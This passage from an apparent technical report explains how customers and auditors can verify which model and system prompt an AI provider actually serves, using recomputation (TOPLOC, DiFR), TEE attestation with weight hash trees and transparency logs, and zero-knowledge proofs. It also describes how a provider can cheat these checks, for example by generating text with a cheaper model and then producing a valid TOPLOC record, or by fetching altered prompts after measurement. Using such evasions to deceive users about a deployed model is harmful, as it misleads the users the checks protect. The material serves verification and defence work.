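Volunteers can help audit equal treatment without handing over their histories. They send a fixed set of questions from their own accounts and share only the answers, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo's participants did. The answers may still reveal something from memory, so volunteers should read them before sharing. This method tests the effect of real histories and makes the answers comparable, but recruiting enough people is expensive. Wang, Ho and Koyejo kept to 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys. With 13 answers per person, collecting 680 answers per group would take at least 53 people in each.

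## Checking answers by recomputing them

A verifier who has the same weights as the provider can check a single answer by repeating part of the computation that produced it and comparing the results. Statistical tests instead compare many answers and look for a shift in the average. Recomputing works on answers real users received, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on test accounts.

Checking an answer is faster than writing it. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token it writes. The verifier already has the finished text, so the model can process all the tokens in one pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) estimate in *DiFR* that checking is often three to five times faster.

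The single pass also keeps small differences from growing. When copies generate text separately, one different token can make the rest diverge, as in Cai and colleagues' test at temperature zero. Here the verifier feeds the provider's tokens into the reference copy and checks which token the copy would have picked at each position, so a mismatch affects only that position.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

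Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A language model adds up many numbers for every token. Graphics chips split these sums among their cores in ways that depend on the hardware, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies batch size as the main reason hosted models give varying results. The same batch gives the same numbers every time, but users can't control how many other people send requests at the same moment.

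The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Chauvin and colleagues saw similar variation at OpenAI, where GPT-4.1's logprobs for the prompt "x" fluctuated around a steady average for two weeks.

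Some software causes answers to vary even when no other requests are running. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt repeatedly on one type of chip and got different answers until they switched off a default attention routine. At one position, a token's raw score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to put another token first.

The verifier's single pass also changes the rounding. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compared answers written one token at a time with answers written by processing several tokens per pass. The answers were identical 94% of the time, and every divergence began where the top two tokens had almost the same score. A verifier can allow for mismatches from an honest provider by measuring how close those scores were.

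### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Another solution is to remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. Its "batch-invariant" kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. It normally handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, but took 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 with an improved one.

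The serving program SGLang has since adopted these kernels (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). On a shared server, however, one customer's need for repeatable results can slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) found that throughput for a batch of 11 requests fell by 56% if even one of them required repeatable results. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of up to 74%.

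Zhao and colleagues get repeatable results with standard kernels. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant kernels. Qi and colleagues process prompts together but give each one a row of fixed width, which added less than 1% to the response time of ordinary batching in their main tests.

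None of these three methods guarantees the same numbers on a different type of chip or with different software versions, so a verifier who wants an exact match has to copy the provider's setup. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does this by requiring one type of graphics chip. The operator publishes an encrypted log of each answer, and anyone can request a rerun during a set period. The rerun must match the original byte for byte, so one honest checker is enough to expose a false answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a library called RepOps that keeps the order of operations the same across different types of hardware.

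The alternative is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a permitted error for each operation in the model. If the two sides disagree about a result, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little compute to check.

### TOPLOC: a record of the model's activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer.

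1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the activations from the model's last layer and selects the 128 largest. (Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 for each token.) Rounding mostly disturbs small values, so the largest ones stay similar on different machines.
2. The provider encodes the positions and values of these 128 numbers as a polynomial and sends its coefficients. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need.
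3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the reference copy in one pass and finds its 128 largest activations.
4. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at those positions and compares the results with the reference copy's values. Computers store such numbers as an exponent, which sets the rough size, and a mantissa, which holds the remaining digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

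Suppose the record covered only two activations, 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5. The line y = 2x + 3 passes through both points, so the provider sends the numbers 2 and 3. A verifier whose largest activations are at the same positions recovers 7 and 13. If the verifier's largest activations are at positions 1 and 4, the line gives 5 and 11, which are unlikely to match its activations there.

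In tests with different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs with the wrong model had at least 125, and even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67. Ong and colleagues report perfect accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after examining these errors. This probably matters little for large changes, because the gaps are wide. Small prompt edits and light fine-tuning are harder to detect, and the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations is narrow.

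A provider can also write the answer with a cheap model and then run the advertised model once over the finished text to produce a valid record. If that pass costs a third to a fifth as much as writing the answer, the provider can still save money. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say fixing it requires checking how the provider chose the tokens.

Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, used it to check answers generated by machines outside its control before training a reasoning model on them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checking the answers was up to 100 times faster than generating them. The project rewarded the machines' operators for valid batches, penalized them for invalid ones, and checked the choice of tokens separately.

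*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) verifies the model without rerunning it. A trusted platform trains two small networks for each model. The provider uses one to compress the model's activations on the prompt into a short list of numbers. The customer uses the other to predict something about the prompt from that list, such as which words the prompt contains. The prediction should be right only if the advertised model produced the activations.

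A check takes less than a hundredth of a second. It wrongly failed an honest provider on 3.49% of prompts on average, and passed a smaller substitute model on fewer than 3%. In a basic version without a secret, a provider could invent numbers that passed 99.9% of the time. The full method therefore depends on a secret, but Ong and colleagues warn that a provider might obtain it by signing up as a customer. The check also uses activations from the prompt, so it doesn't show which model wrote the answer.

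### DiFR: a shared random seed

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of tokens directly. The software that runs the model draws tokens using random numbers generated from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them. A verifier who knows the seed can repeat the draw.

Many serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, add random noise to every token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The noise is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked in proportion to its probability. The table applies this method to the breakfast example at temperature 1, using invented noise values.

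| Next token | Logprob | Noise from the seed | Total, original model | Total, quantized copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | −0.357 | 0.1 | −0.257 | −0.286 |
| eggs | −1.609 | 1.3 | −0.309 | −0.261 |
| porridge | −2.303 | 0.5 | −1.803 | −1.707 |

With this seed, the original model picks toast and the quantized copy picks eggs. Without the seed, a verifier would learn almost nothing from "eggs", because the original model picks it 20% of the time. With the seed, the verifier expects toast and scores the mismatch:

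gap = highest total − total of the provider's token

Both totals come from the reference copy, so the gap here is about 0.05. A matching token has a gap of zero. Rounding alone could cause a gap this small, so the verifier caps the largest gaps, averages them all over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs. Averaging works because different weights shift a model's scores systematically, while rounding only adds noise (*IMMACULATE*, 2026).

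In the tests, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. But slightly misconfigured models often matched on more than 95%, so this version, Token-DiFR, needs many tokens to tell the two apart. A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer. The provider uses a shared random matrix to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers. The verifier does the same, then measures the distance between the two results. Activation-DiFR needs no shared seed and sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

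The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The scores are AUCs that count only false-alarm rates below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Deviation | Token-DiFR, 100 tokens | Token-DiFR, 1,000 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
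| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Activation-DiFR can't detect a wrong seed or temperature because these affect only the choice of token. Token-DiFR missed the temperature change because honest runs on two types of chip differed by about as much. When the provider and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

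Karvonen and colleagues had to decide which differences to accept from an honest provider. They left one serving program out of their main results for this model because its differences were about as large as those caused by an 8-bit cache. Including it would have reduced false accusations against honest providers but made the 8-bit cache harder to detect.

The shared seed also prevents the cheat that works against TOPLOC, because a cheap model's text will contain many tokens the real model wouldn't have picked with that seed. Activation-DiFR alone has the same weakness as TOPLOC, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two versions where confidence matters most. They haven't tested either version with speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens for the main model to approve.

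### Audits at temperature zero

At temperature zero, there is no random draw, so an outsider with the weights can use Token-DiFR without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per company.

Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched an 8-bit copy, as both companies had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama chat format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. The researchers therefore treat a high divergence score as evidence of a different setup, which may or may not give worse answers.

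The public software package *token-difr* can run such an audit without a graphics chip. It sends 100 prompts to a provider, then gets the probability of each returned token from a copy of the model hosted by the company Fireworks. An audit usually costs less than two cents. Match rates are generally above 95%. A different system prompt typically lowers the rate by 5 to 20 percentage points, and a different model lowers it by 20 or more.

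The auditor then has to trust Fireworks, which had the most suspected changes per endpoint in the 2025 logprob survey. The package's documentation suggests comparing Fireworks with the developer's own API, or with saved answers from a copy of the model that the auditor has run.

A dishonest provider could use the right model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary requests, the verifier needs the seed and the provider's sampling method, and providers have not standardized either. The later conference version of *DiFR* notes that if providers standardized both, a verifier could check any logged request after the fact.

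### Checking a random sample

A verifier doesn't need to recompute every answer. If a share *f* of the answers is false and the verifier checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are false, the probability that 200 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. About 300 checks raise this to 95%. For a large service, these probabilities hardly depend on how many answers it gives.

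The calculation assumes that each check is reliable. If a check catches a false answer only half the time, the 87% falls to 63%. False alarms also add up. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 200 honest answers would produce about two false accusations.

Token-DiFR is better suited to problems that affect every answer, because the verifier can pool thousands of tokens from different conversations. If only 1% of answers come from a quantized copy, pooling mostly hides them, so the verifier has to judge each answer separately. Activation-DiFR can detect quantization in a single answer from only a few tokens.

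The provider must not know in advance which answers the verifier will check. With a shared seed, or an activation record sent with each answer, the verifier can choose which ones to check after the customer has received them. By then the provider can no longer send those requests to a better model, so recognizing test questions doesn't help it cheat.

### Who can recompute an answer

| Method | What the verifier needs | What the provider has to do |
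|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Weights, full prompt, settings, seed, and usually the same chips and software | Run repeatable arithmetic |
| TOPLOC | Weights and full prompt | Save and send an activation record |
| SVIP | A small trained network, the prompt and a secret | Return compressed activations |
| Token-DiFR, shared seed | Weights, full prompt, settings, seed and sampling method | Use a known seed |
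| Token-DiFR, temperature zero | Weights and full prompt | Nothing |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights and full prompt | Save and send compressed activations |

*TensorCommitments* (2026) points out that TOPLOC's verifier also needs more graphics memory than most individual users have. Those users would have to rely on someone else to run the checks.

For every method except SVIP, the full prompt includes any system prompt the provider added. A hidden instruction makes the reference copy's results differ from the provider's, so the check can fail even if the weights are right. A pass is therefore evidence that the provider used both the claimed model and the claimed instructions for that answer, unless the hidden change was too small to detect.

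Customers of a closed model lack the weights, the hidden prompt and the seed, as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*. Only the developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, can recompute the answers. The developer could use these methods to check for faults on its own servers or at the cloud companies that host its models. Karvonen and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 sampling fault as an example of why providers need such checks.

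An outside verifier would also have to read the conversations it checks, which may be private. Alves and colleagues address this by decrypting disputed conversations only inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for closed models. The customer requests that selected blocks of the computation be rerun inside such an environment, then checks whether the results match within a tolerance.

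## Hardware attestation of the model and its instructions

With hardware attestation, the provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the chip signs a report about the software loaded there. The user's device checks this report before sending a question, so the provider can't pass by recognizing an auditor's questions. The device needs neither a reference copy of the model nor a statistical test. Checking an answer by recomputing it, by contrast, requires an outsider to have the model's weights and read the user's conversation.

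### Following one request

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype service that runs Llama 3 8B on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip (GPU). A request goes through these steps:

1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operator can't read.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes hashes of the software it loads. These hashes are the measurements, and any change to the software changes them.
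3. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and gives out the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it.
4. The processor and the GPU each sign a report. The processor's report contains the measurements and a hash that includes the public key. An Intel service verifies both reports and combines them into one signed token.
5. The user's device checks that Intel's signature is valid, that the measurements and security settings are the expected ones, and that the public key it received matches the hash in the report.
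6. If all three checks pass, the device encrypts the question so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The virtual machine decrypts it, runs the model, encrypts the answer and deletes its copy of the conversation.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains the GPU's part in more detail. The verifier sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU includes in its report so that nobody can reuse an old report. The GPU signs the report with a key that traces back to an identity key built into the chip. The verifier then compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

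Without the check on the public key, a provider could get a valid report from one machine and answer from another. Some customers see attestation results without this check. Cohere's *Verifying deployment* describes a green shield in the company's app that opens a model's attestation details. Cohere warns that nothing ties those details to the customer's connection, so they don't prove which environment served a request.

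### Covering the weights

These steps can prove which software started without proving which model it loaded. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts open models in TEEs, points out that the processor takes its measurements at startup, before the serving program reads the weights from disk. A provider could therefore replace a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one without changing the measurements. The checks listed for the *OpenPcc* prototype cover the firmware, the debugging settings and the GPU, but not the model's weights.

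Tinfoil solves this with a hash tree. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single root hash is left, which changes if any block changes. A model of 140 gigabytes has about 34 million blocks, so this takes four rounds of grouping.

The processor measures the operating system's startup instructions, which include the root hash. When the serving program reads the weights, the operating system checks every block against the root hash and returns an error if one doesn't match. The signed report therefore covers the weights even before the machine loads them. For a public model, anyone can download the same version, compute the root hash and compare it with the one in the report. A quantized copy would have a different root hash.

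A provider can treat the system prompt and settings in the same way. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a configuration file that lists the model's root hash and the serving software. The file's hash is also part of the measured startup instructions. A provider could add the system prompt, temperature and maximum input length to such a file.

Hashing the prompt isn't enough, because a program could load the approved file and then ignore it. The measured code has to put that prompt before every request, accept no other hidden instructions and send every request to the named model. If the code includes a router or a fallback model, the rules for using them must be in the measured files too. Someone also has to read the code to confirm all this, since the attestation report shows only that the provider is running that same code.

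### A changed prompt and a fetched prompt

Suppose the measured file contains the system prompt "Answer questions about food", and the provider adds the line "Recommend Acme cereal where you can". The file's hash changes, which changes the startup instructions and therefore the measurement in the signed report. A device that accepts only the old measurement won't connect. To keep the service running, the provider has to publish the new measurement, which shows anyone watching the published values that something has changed. The provider also has to publish the file, because a hash doesn't reveal what changed.

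If the approved code downloads the prompt from the provider's server whenever the model starts, the provider can add the cereal line there without changing the code. The measurement stays the same and all three checks pass, even though every user now gets the new instruction. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains more generally that a trusted computer can guarantee that a program fetched data from a particular source, but not that the data is right.

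The provider can fix this and still download the prompt. The approved code could contain the prompt's expected hash and refuse any prompt that doesn't match. For prompts that change often, the code could accept only those whose hashes are already in a public log.

The security company Trail of Bits reported the same weakness in WhatsApp's system, which loaded configuration files after the processor had taken its measurements (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). A changed setting could therefore affect the approved software without changing the measurement. Trail of Bits rated this risk high.

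Attestation would have only partly helped with Grok's July 2025 fault, when a code update added discarded instructions back to the prompt. If xAI had measured all of that code, the update would have changed the measurement. But only someone who read the new code would have known that it restored the old instructions.

### Why the hashes have to be public

The user's device needs a list of measurements to accept. If the provider supplies the list privately, it can send one list to Alice and another to Bob. Both devices will report success, even if the server handling Alice's requests runs a worse model.

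A transparency log prevents this if every device accepts only measurements that appear in it. To give Alice a special version, the provider has to enter it in a record that Bob and outside auditors can also see. The log is usually a hash tree built from log entries instead of blocks of weights. Anyone who has kept an earlier root hash can check that later versions of the log still contain all the earlier entries.

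The provider could still keep two logs and show Alice a different one than it shows other users. To rule this out, users need to compare root hashes or rely on an independent party that sees the whole log. Cloudflare currently runs an outside log that WhatsApp uses for this purpose, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

A log shows outsiders that a new version exists, but they may have to wait to examine it. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant update comes out first. A change could therefore be in use for almost three months before researchers can inspect it.

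A provider can also treat users differently while running only logged software. The code might read the account name and give some users less reasoning time, or the provider might send some users to an older version that is still in the log. Trail of Bits noted that entries in WhatsApp's log did not expire, though it listed this as informational rather than a serious fault.

Apple's system makes it harder to give a particular person a worse model because it hides who is asking. Each request carries a single-use credential that isn't tied to the user, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. The software that assigns requests to machines therefore can't single anyone out. Apple designed this to stop attackers from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. Someone whose question reveals who they are could still be given a worse model.

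### What it costs

Encrypting memory and the links between chips slows a model down, but only slightly in most tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100 GPUs. The loss shrank as the GPUs processed more or longer requests together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. The table gives the loss of throughput compared with the same type of chip without protection.

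| Study | Hardware | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3 8B, vLLM | 15.4% with one request, 2.9% with 64 at once |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100 | Llama 3 8B, vLLM | 3.8% (median of 16 settings) |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | 62.8% with one request, 35.0% with 64 at once |
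| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Several models, mainly SGLang | About 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

Cai and colleagues also found that the wait for the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request and from 68 to 79 with 64 at once. Few users would notice the difference. Providers usually handle many requests at once, so the 2.9% loss of throughput is a better guide to their costs than the 15.4%.

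Asad and Grunseid traced most of the avoidable loss to communication between the processor and the GPU. With protection on, every instruction the processor submits takes about 12 microseconds longer. They simulated writing one token for each of eight requests, a step that took about 181 submissions and ran 2.41 times as long with protection on. When the software combined all the work into one submission, it took only 1.04 times as long. On a real model of 229 billion parameters, protection reduced performance by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, because the chips also have to encrypt what they send one another.

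Configuration may also explain why Schambach and colleagues measured such large losses, but they used a different chip and different serving software, so this is a guess. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a vendor of this technology, and they didn't measure attestation or startup time.

*OpenPcc* measured about two seconds to get a fresh attestation token, which a device can reuse for five minutes. If the machine answers about 200 requests in that time, attestation adds an average of roughly 11 milliseconds to each. Checking the weights adds a delay only when the machine loads them. Tinfoil found that loading took about 80% longer, after which the model ran at full speed. The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files.

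All these tests used GPUs with built-in protection. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use an ordinary GPU by having a protected processor check its work. The method builds on a standard shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. If the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the processor generates a random list of numbers, r, and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, the method produced the first token 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than running everything on the protected processor. It verifies the results but doesn't keep the conversation private from whoever controls the GPU.

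### What deployed services prove

The largest attested services aim to keep conversations private. They also produce some evidence about the model and its instructions, but the amount varies.

| Service | What the user's device checks | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The machine runs software in the public log | Apple protects the model files against tampering | No specific promise about prompts |
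| Google's Private AI Compute | The first server in the chain is genuine | Google's internal checks | No specific promise about prompts |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | The measurements match an outside log | An outside review covered how the system selects models | Meta provides log proofs for prompts |
| Tinfoil, for open models | The measurements match a public log, directly or through a router | Anyone can recompute the root hash of the weights | Settings in the public configuration file are measured |

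An iPhone encrypts a request only to machines whose measurements are in Apple's public log. Apple protects the model files in the same way as the operating system, so a machine should not be able to load altered weights unnoticed. But Apple promises to publish only the operating system, applications and other executables, and doesn't mention the weights. A user can therefore verify that a machine runs a logged version, but not that it runs a particular model known to outsiders. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on settings that can change while the software is running. An auditor would have to find out whether any of these settings affect the model's instructions.

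In 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending the service to Google's data centers, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple still decides which software its devices accept. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

In Google's Private AI Compute, the user's device checks only the first server directly. Each server then checks the next, up to the machine running Gemini. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers check one another against internal reference values. Google publishes hashes of its application software before using it, but at launch outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to let them. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the system's security, describes the system's purpose as giving data in the cloud the same privacy as data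 on the device. The launch version therefore offered privacy protections, but no independent proof of which Gemini model answered.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a connection in which the device compares the machine's measurements with an outside log before sending a message. NCC Group's review of the system (2025) covered log proofs for the software images and the models' prompts, as well as model selection and the prompt templates for summarizing messages. This is the clearest sign among the three large services that the design extends to instructions, but it doesn't show that outsiders can read the prompts or identify the weights.

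Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them serious. One was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the software images from source code. Without rebuilding them, a reviewer may see that a hash is in the log but be unable to tell which source code produced it.

For open models, Tinfoil offers the strongest evidence of model identity, because customers can compute the hash of the public weights themselves. Requests to its main API go first to an attested router, which checks the machine running the model before forwarding them. The router's measured software includes the list that links each model name to its public code repository, so Tinfoil can't change those links without changing the router's measurement.

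Tinfoil's router accepts the latest logged release from the repository, so a model name works like an alias even though attestation covers every step. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights, the router would start using it, and a customer who checked only the router would see no failure, though the change would be visible in the public log. A customer who needs a fixed version can look up the release tag and measurement that the router reports for each machine.

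Providers of closed models have shown interest in the technology but do not yet offer comparable proof to most customers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* outlines a design to protect the model owner's weights and the user's data from the company running the machines. *OpenPcc* describes the paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

### What users still have to trust

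Cai and colleagues point out that attestation replaces trust in the provider's word with trust in the chip makers. Whoever holds the signing keys can vouch for false measurements. When Apple uses its own chips, it both makes the hardware and runs the service. On Google's machines, Apple requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for any component that could leak user data.

Even genuine chips can have known faults. The *OpenPcc* prototype accepts processors that Intel marks as out of date, which keeps the service available but weakens the guarantee. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), whose author supports the technology, the technology's record of vulnerabilities "grows every year". A device therefore needs a policy for rejecting old hardware and firmware as well as unknown software.

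The approved software is another weak point. Chrapek and colleagues note that a confidential virtual machine requires trust in a whole operating system, which gives attackers more to exploit than a small protected program would. Schambach and colleagues warn that administrators of a common cluster management system can enter a running confidential virtual machine unless its designers prevent this. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises providers to let customers attest all the software they have to trust. Even a complete measurement doesn't show that the software is free of bugs, and exploiting one after startup may not change the measurement.

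Users also rely on the software that performs the checks, which Apple writes for the iPhone and Meta writes for WhatsApp. Either company could in principle release a version that skips a check, so auditors need to examine the software on the user's device as well as the service.

For a closed model, the hash of the weights means little to outsiders because they have nothing to compare it with. They can still compare hashes over time and between users to check whether the weights have changed and whether everyone gets the same ones. To help outsiders verify which model is being served, the developer could publish the hash in its safety report, and an auditor who had inspected the weights could confirm it.

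Physical attacks are a particular problem because the provider under suspicion may own the machine. In 2025, several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat memory protections on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases obtaining keys used for attestation. Both companies replied that these features are not designed to stop such attacks. A provider with a stolen key could sign a report for the advertised model while running another one, and the user's device would accept the report.

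Apple plans for physical attacks. It takes images of its own servers' components before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the servers reach the data center. For the machines at Google, Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of approved hardware. WhatsApp's system originally lacked a comparable safeguard. Trail of Bits found that it didn't tie attestation to Meta's own machines, so a compromised processor elsewhere might have passed as one of them.

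## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider sends a short mathematical proof that an answer came from particular secret weights, and the customer checks it on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. This needs no special hardware, whereas attestation requires the customer to trust a chip that the provider may own and be able to attack. The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof, which was 13 minutes for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model.

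### From commitment to proof

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers, and a commitment to the weights. The commitment is a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, so the provider can't change them later unnoticed.
2. The customer sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns the answer.
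3. The provider generates a proof of one statement: there are weights that match the commitment, and the published architecture with those weights turns this prompt into this answer.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the architecture, the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

An honest provider's proof always passes, while a provider that got the answer some other way has a negligible chance of producing one that does. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

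The commitment is much smaller than the model. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) committed to the 13 billion weights of Llama 2 13B in 986 seconds, and the commitment took up 11 megabytes. The provider makes the commitment once per model.

In the basic form of these proofs, the verifier repeatedly sends the provider random numbers to respond to. To avoid the back-and-forth, the provider can compute each number as a hash of everything it has sent so far, whose value it can't control in practice. This method, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, lets anyone check the finished proof later.

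### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

A verifier can check a matrix multiplication with the random-number shortcut that also lets a protected processor check an ordinary GPU. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider says their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, r = (2, 3), and computes

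B × r = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)

A × (B × r) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)

C × r = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3) = (104, 236)

The results match. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 239, and the check would have failed.

Some wrong products pass the check because their errors cancel out. A provider that knew r in advance could replace the second row of C with (46, 48), which also gives 236. The verifier therefore has to choose r from a very large range after the provider has fixed C. Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do at 12. With a 256-bit prime, a wrong product has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing.

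This check still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, including the secret weights. The sumcheck protocol removes that requirement. It proves the total of a long list of numbers to someone who doesn't add them up.

The provider first turns the list into a polynomial. For the numbers 0, 2, 3 and 6, it can use f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, which gives those four values when x and y are each 0 or 1. It then claims that the four values add up to 11.

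1. The provider adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, g(x) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4, and computes g(4) = 23.
3. The provider sends h(y) = f(4, y) = 7y + 8. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 10, and computes h(10) = 78. It then checks this against a single value of the original polynomial, f(4, 10), which is also 78.

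If the provider claimed a total of 12, it would have to send a false g, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value (27 instead of 23 at x = 4). The provider then has to try to prove that wrong value in the next round, and the final check shows that it is false.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, and *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write a whole multiplication as one sumcheck. At the end, the verifier needs a single value from each matrix's polynomial. For the weights, the provider supplies that value with a short proof that it agrees with the commitment. The basic protocol leaks a few values of the polynomial, but Sun and colleagues report that hiding them adds negligible computation.

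### Softmax, rounding and lookup tables

These protocols handle only addition and multiplication of whole numbers, but a model also uses fractions, division, square roots and exponentials. Developers therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. At a scale of 1,000, 0.357 becomes 357 and 1.609 becomes 1,609. Their product is 574,413, which the provider must divide by 1,000 and round to 574.

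To prove that 574,413 divided by 1,000 rounds down to 574, the provider supplies the result and the remainder, 413, rather than proving each step of the division. The proof shows that 574 × 1,000 + 413 = 574,413 and that the remainder is between 0 and 999. Similarly, the provider can prove that the square root of 30 rounds down to 5 by showing that 5² ≤ 30 < 6². Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *zkGPT* that one such range check could replace the hundreds or thousands of relations that earlier systems used for each operation.

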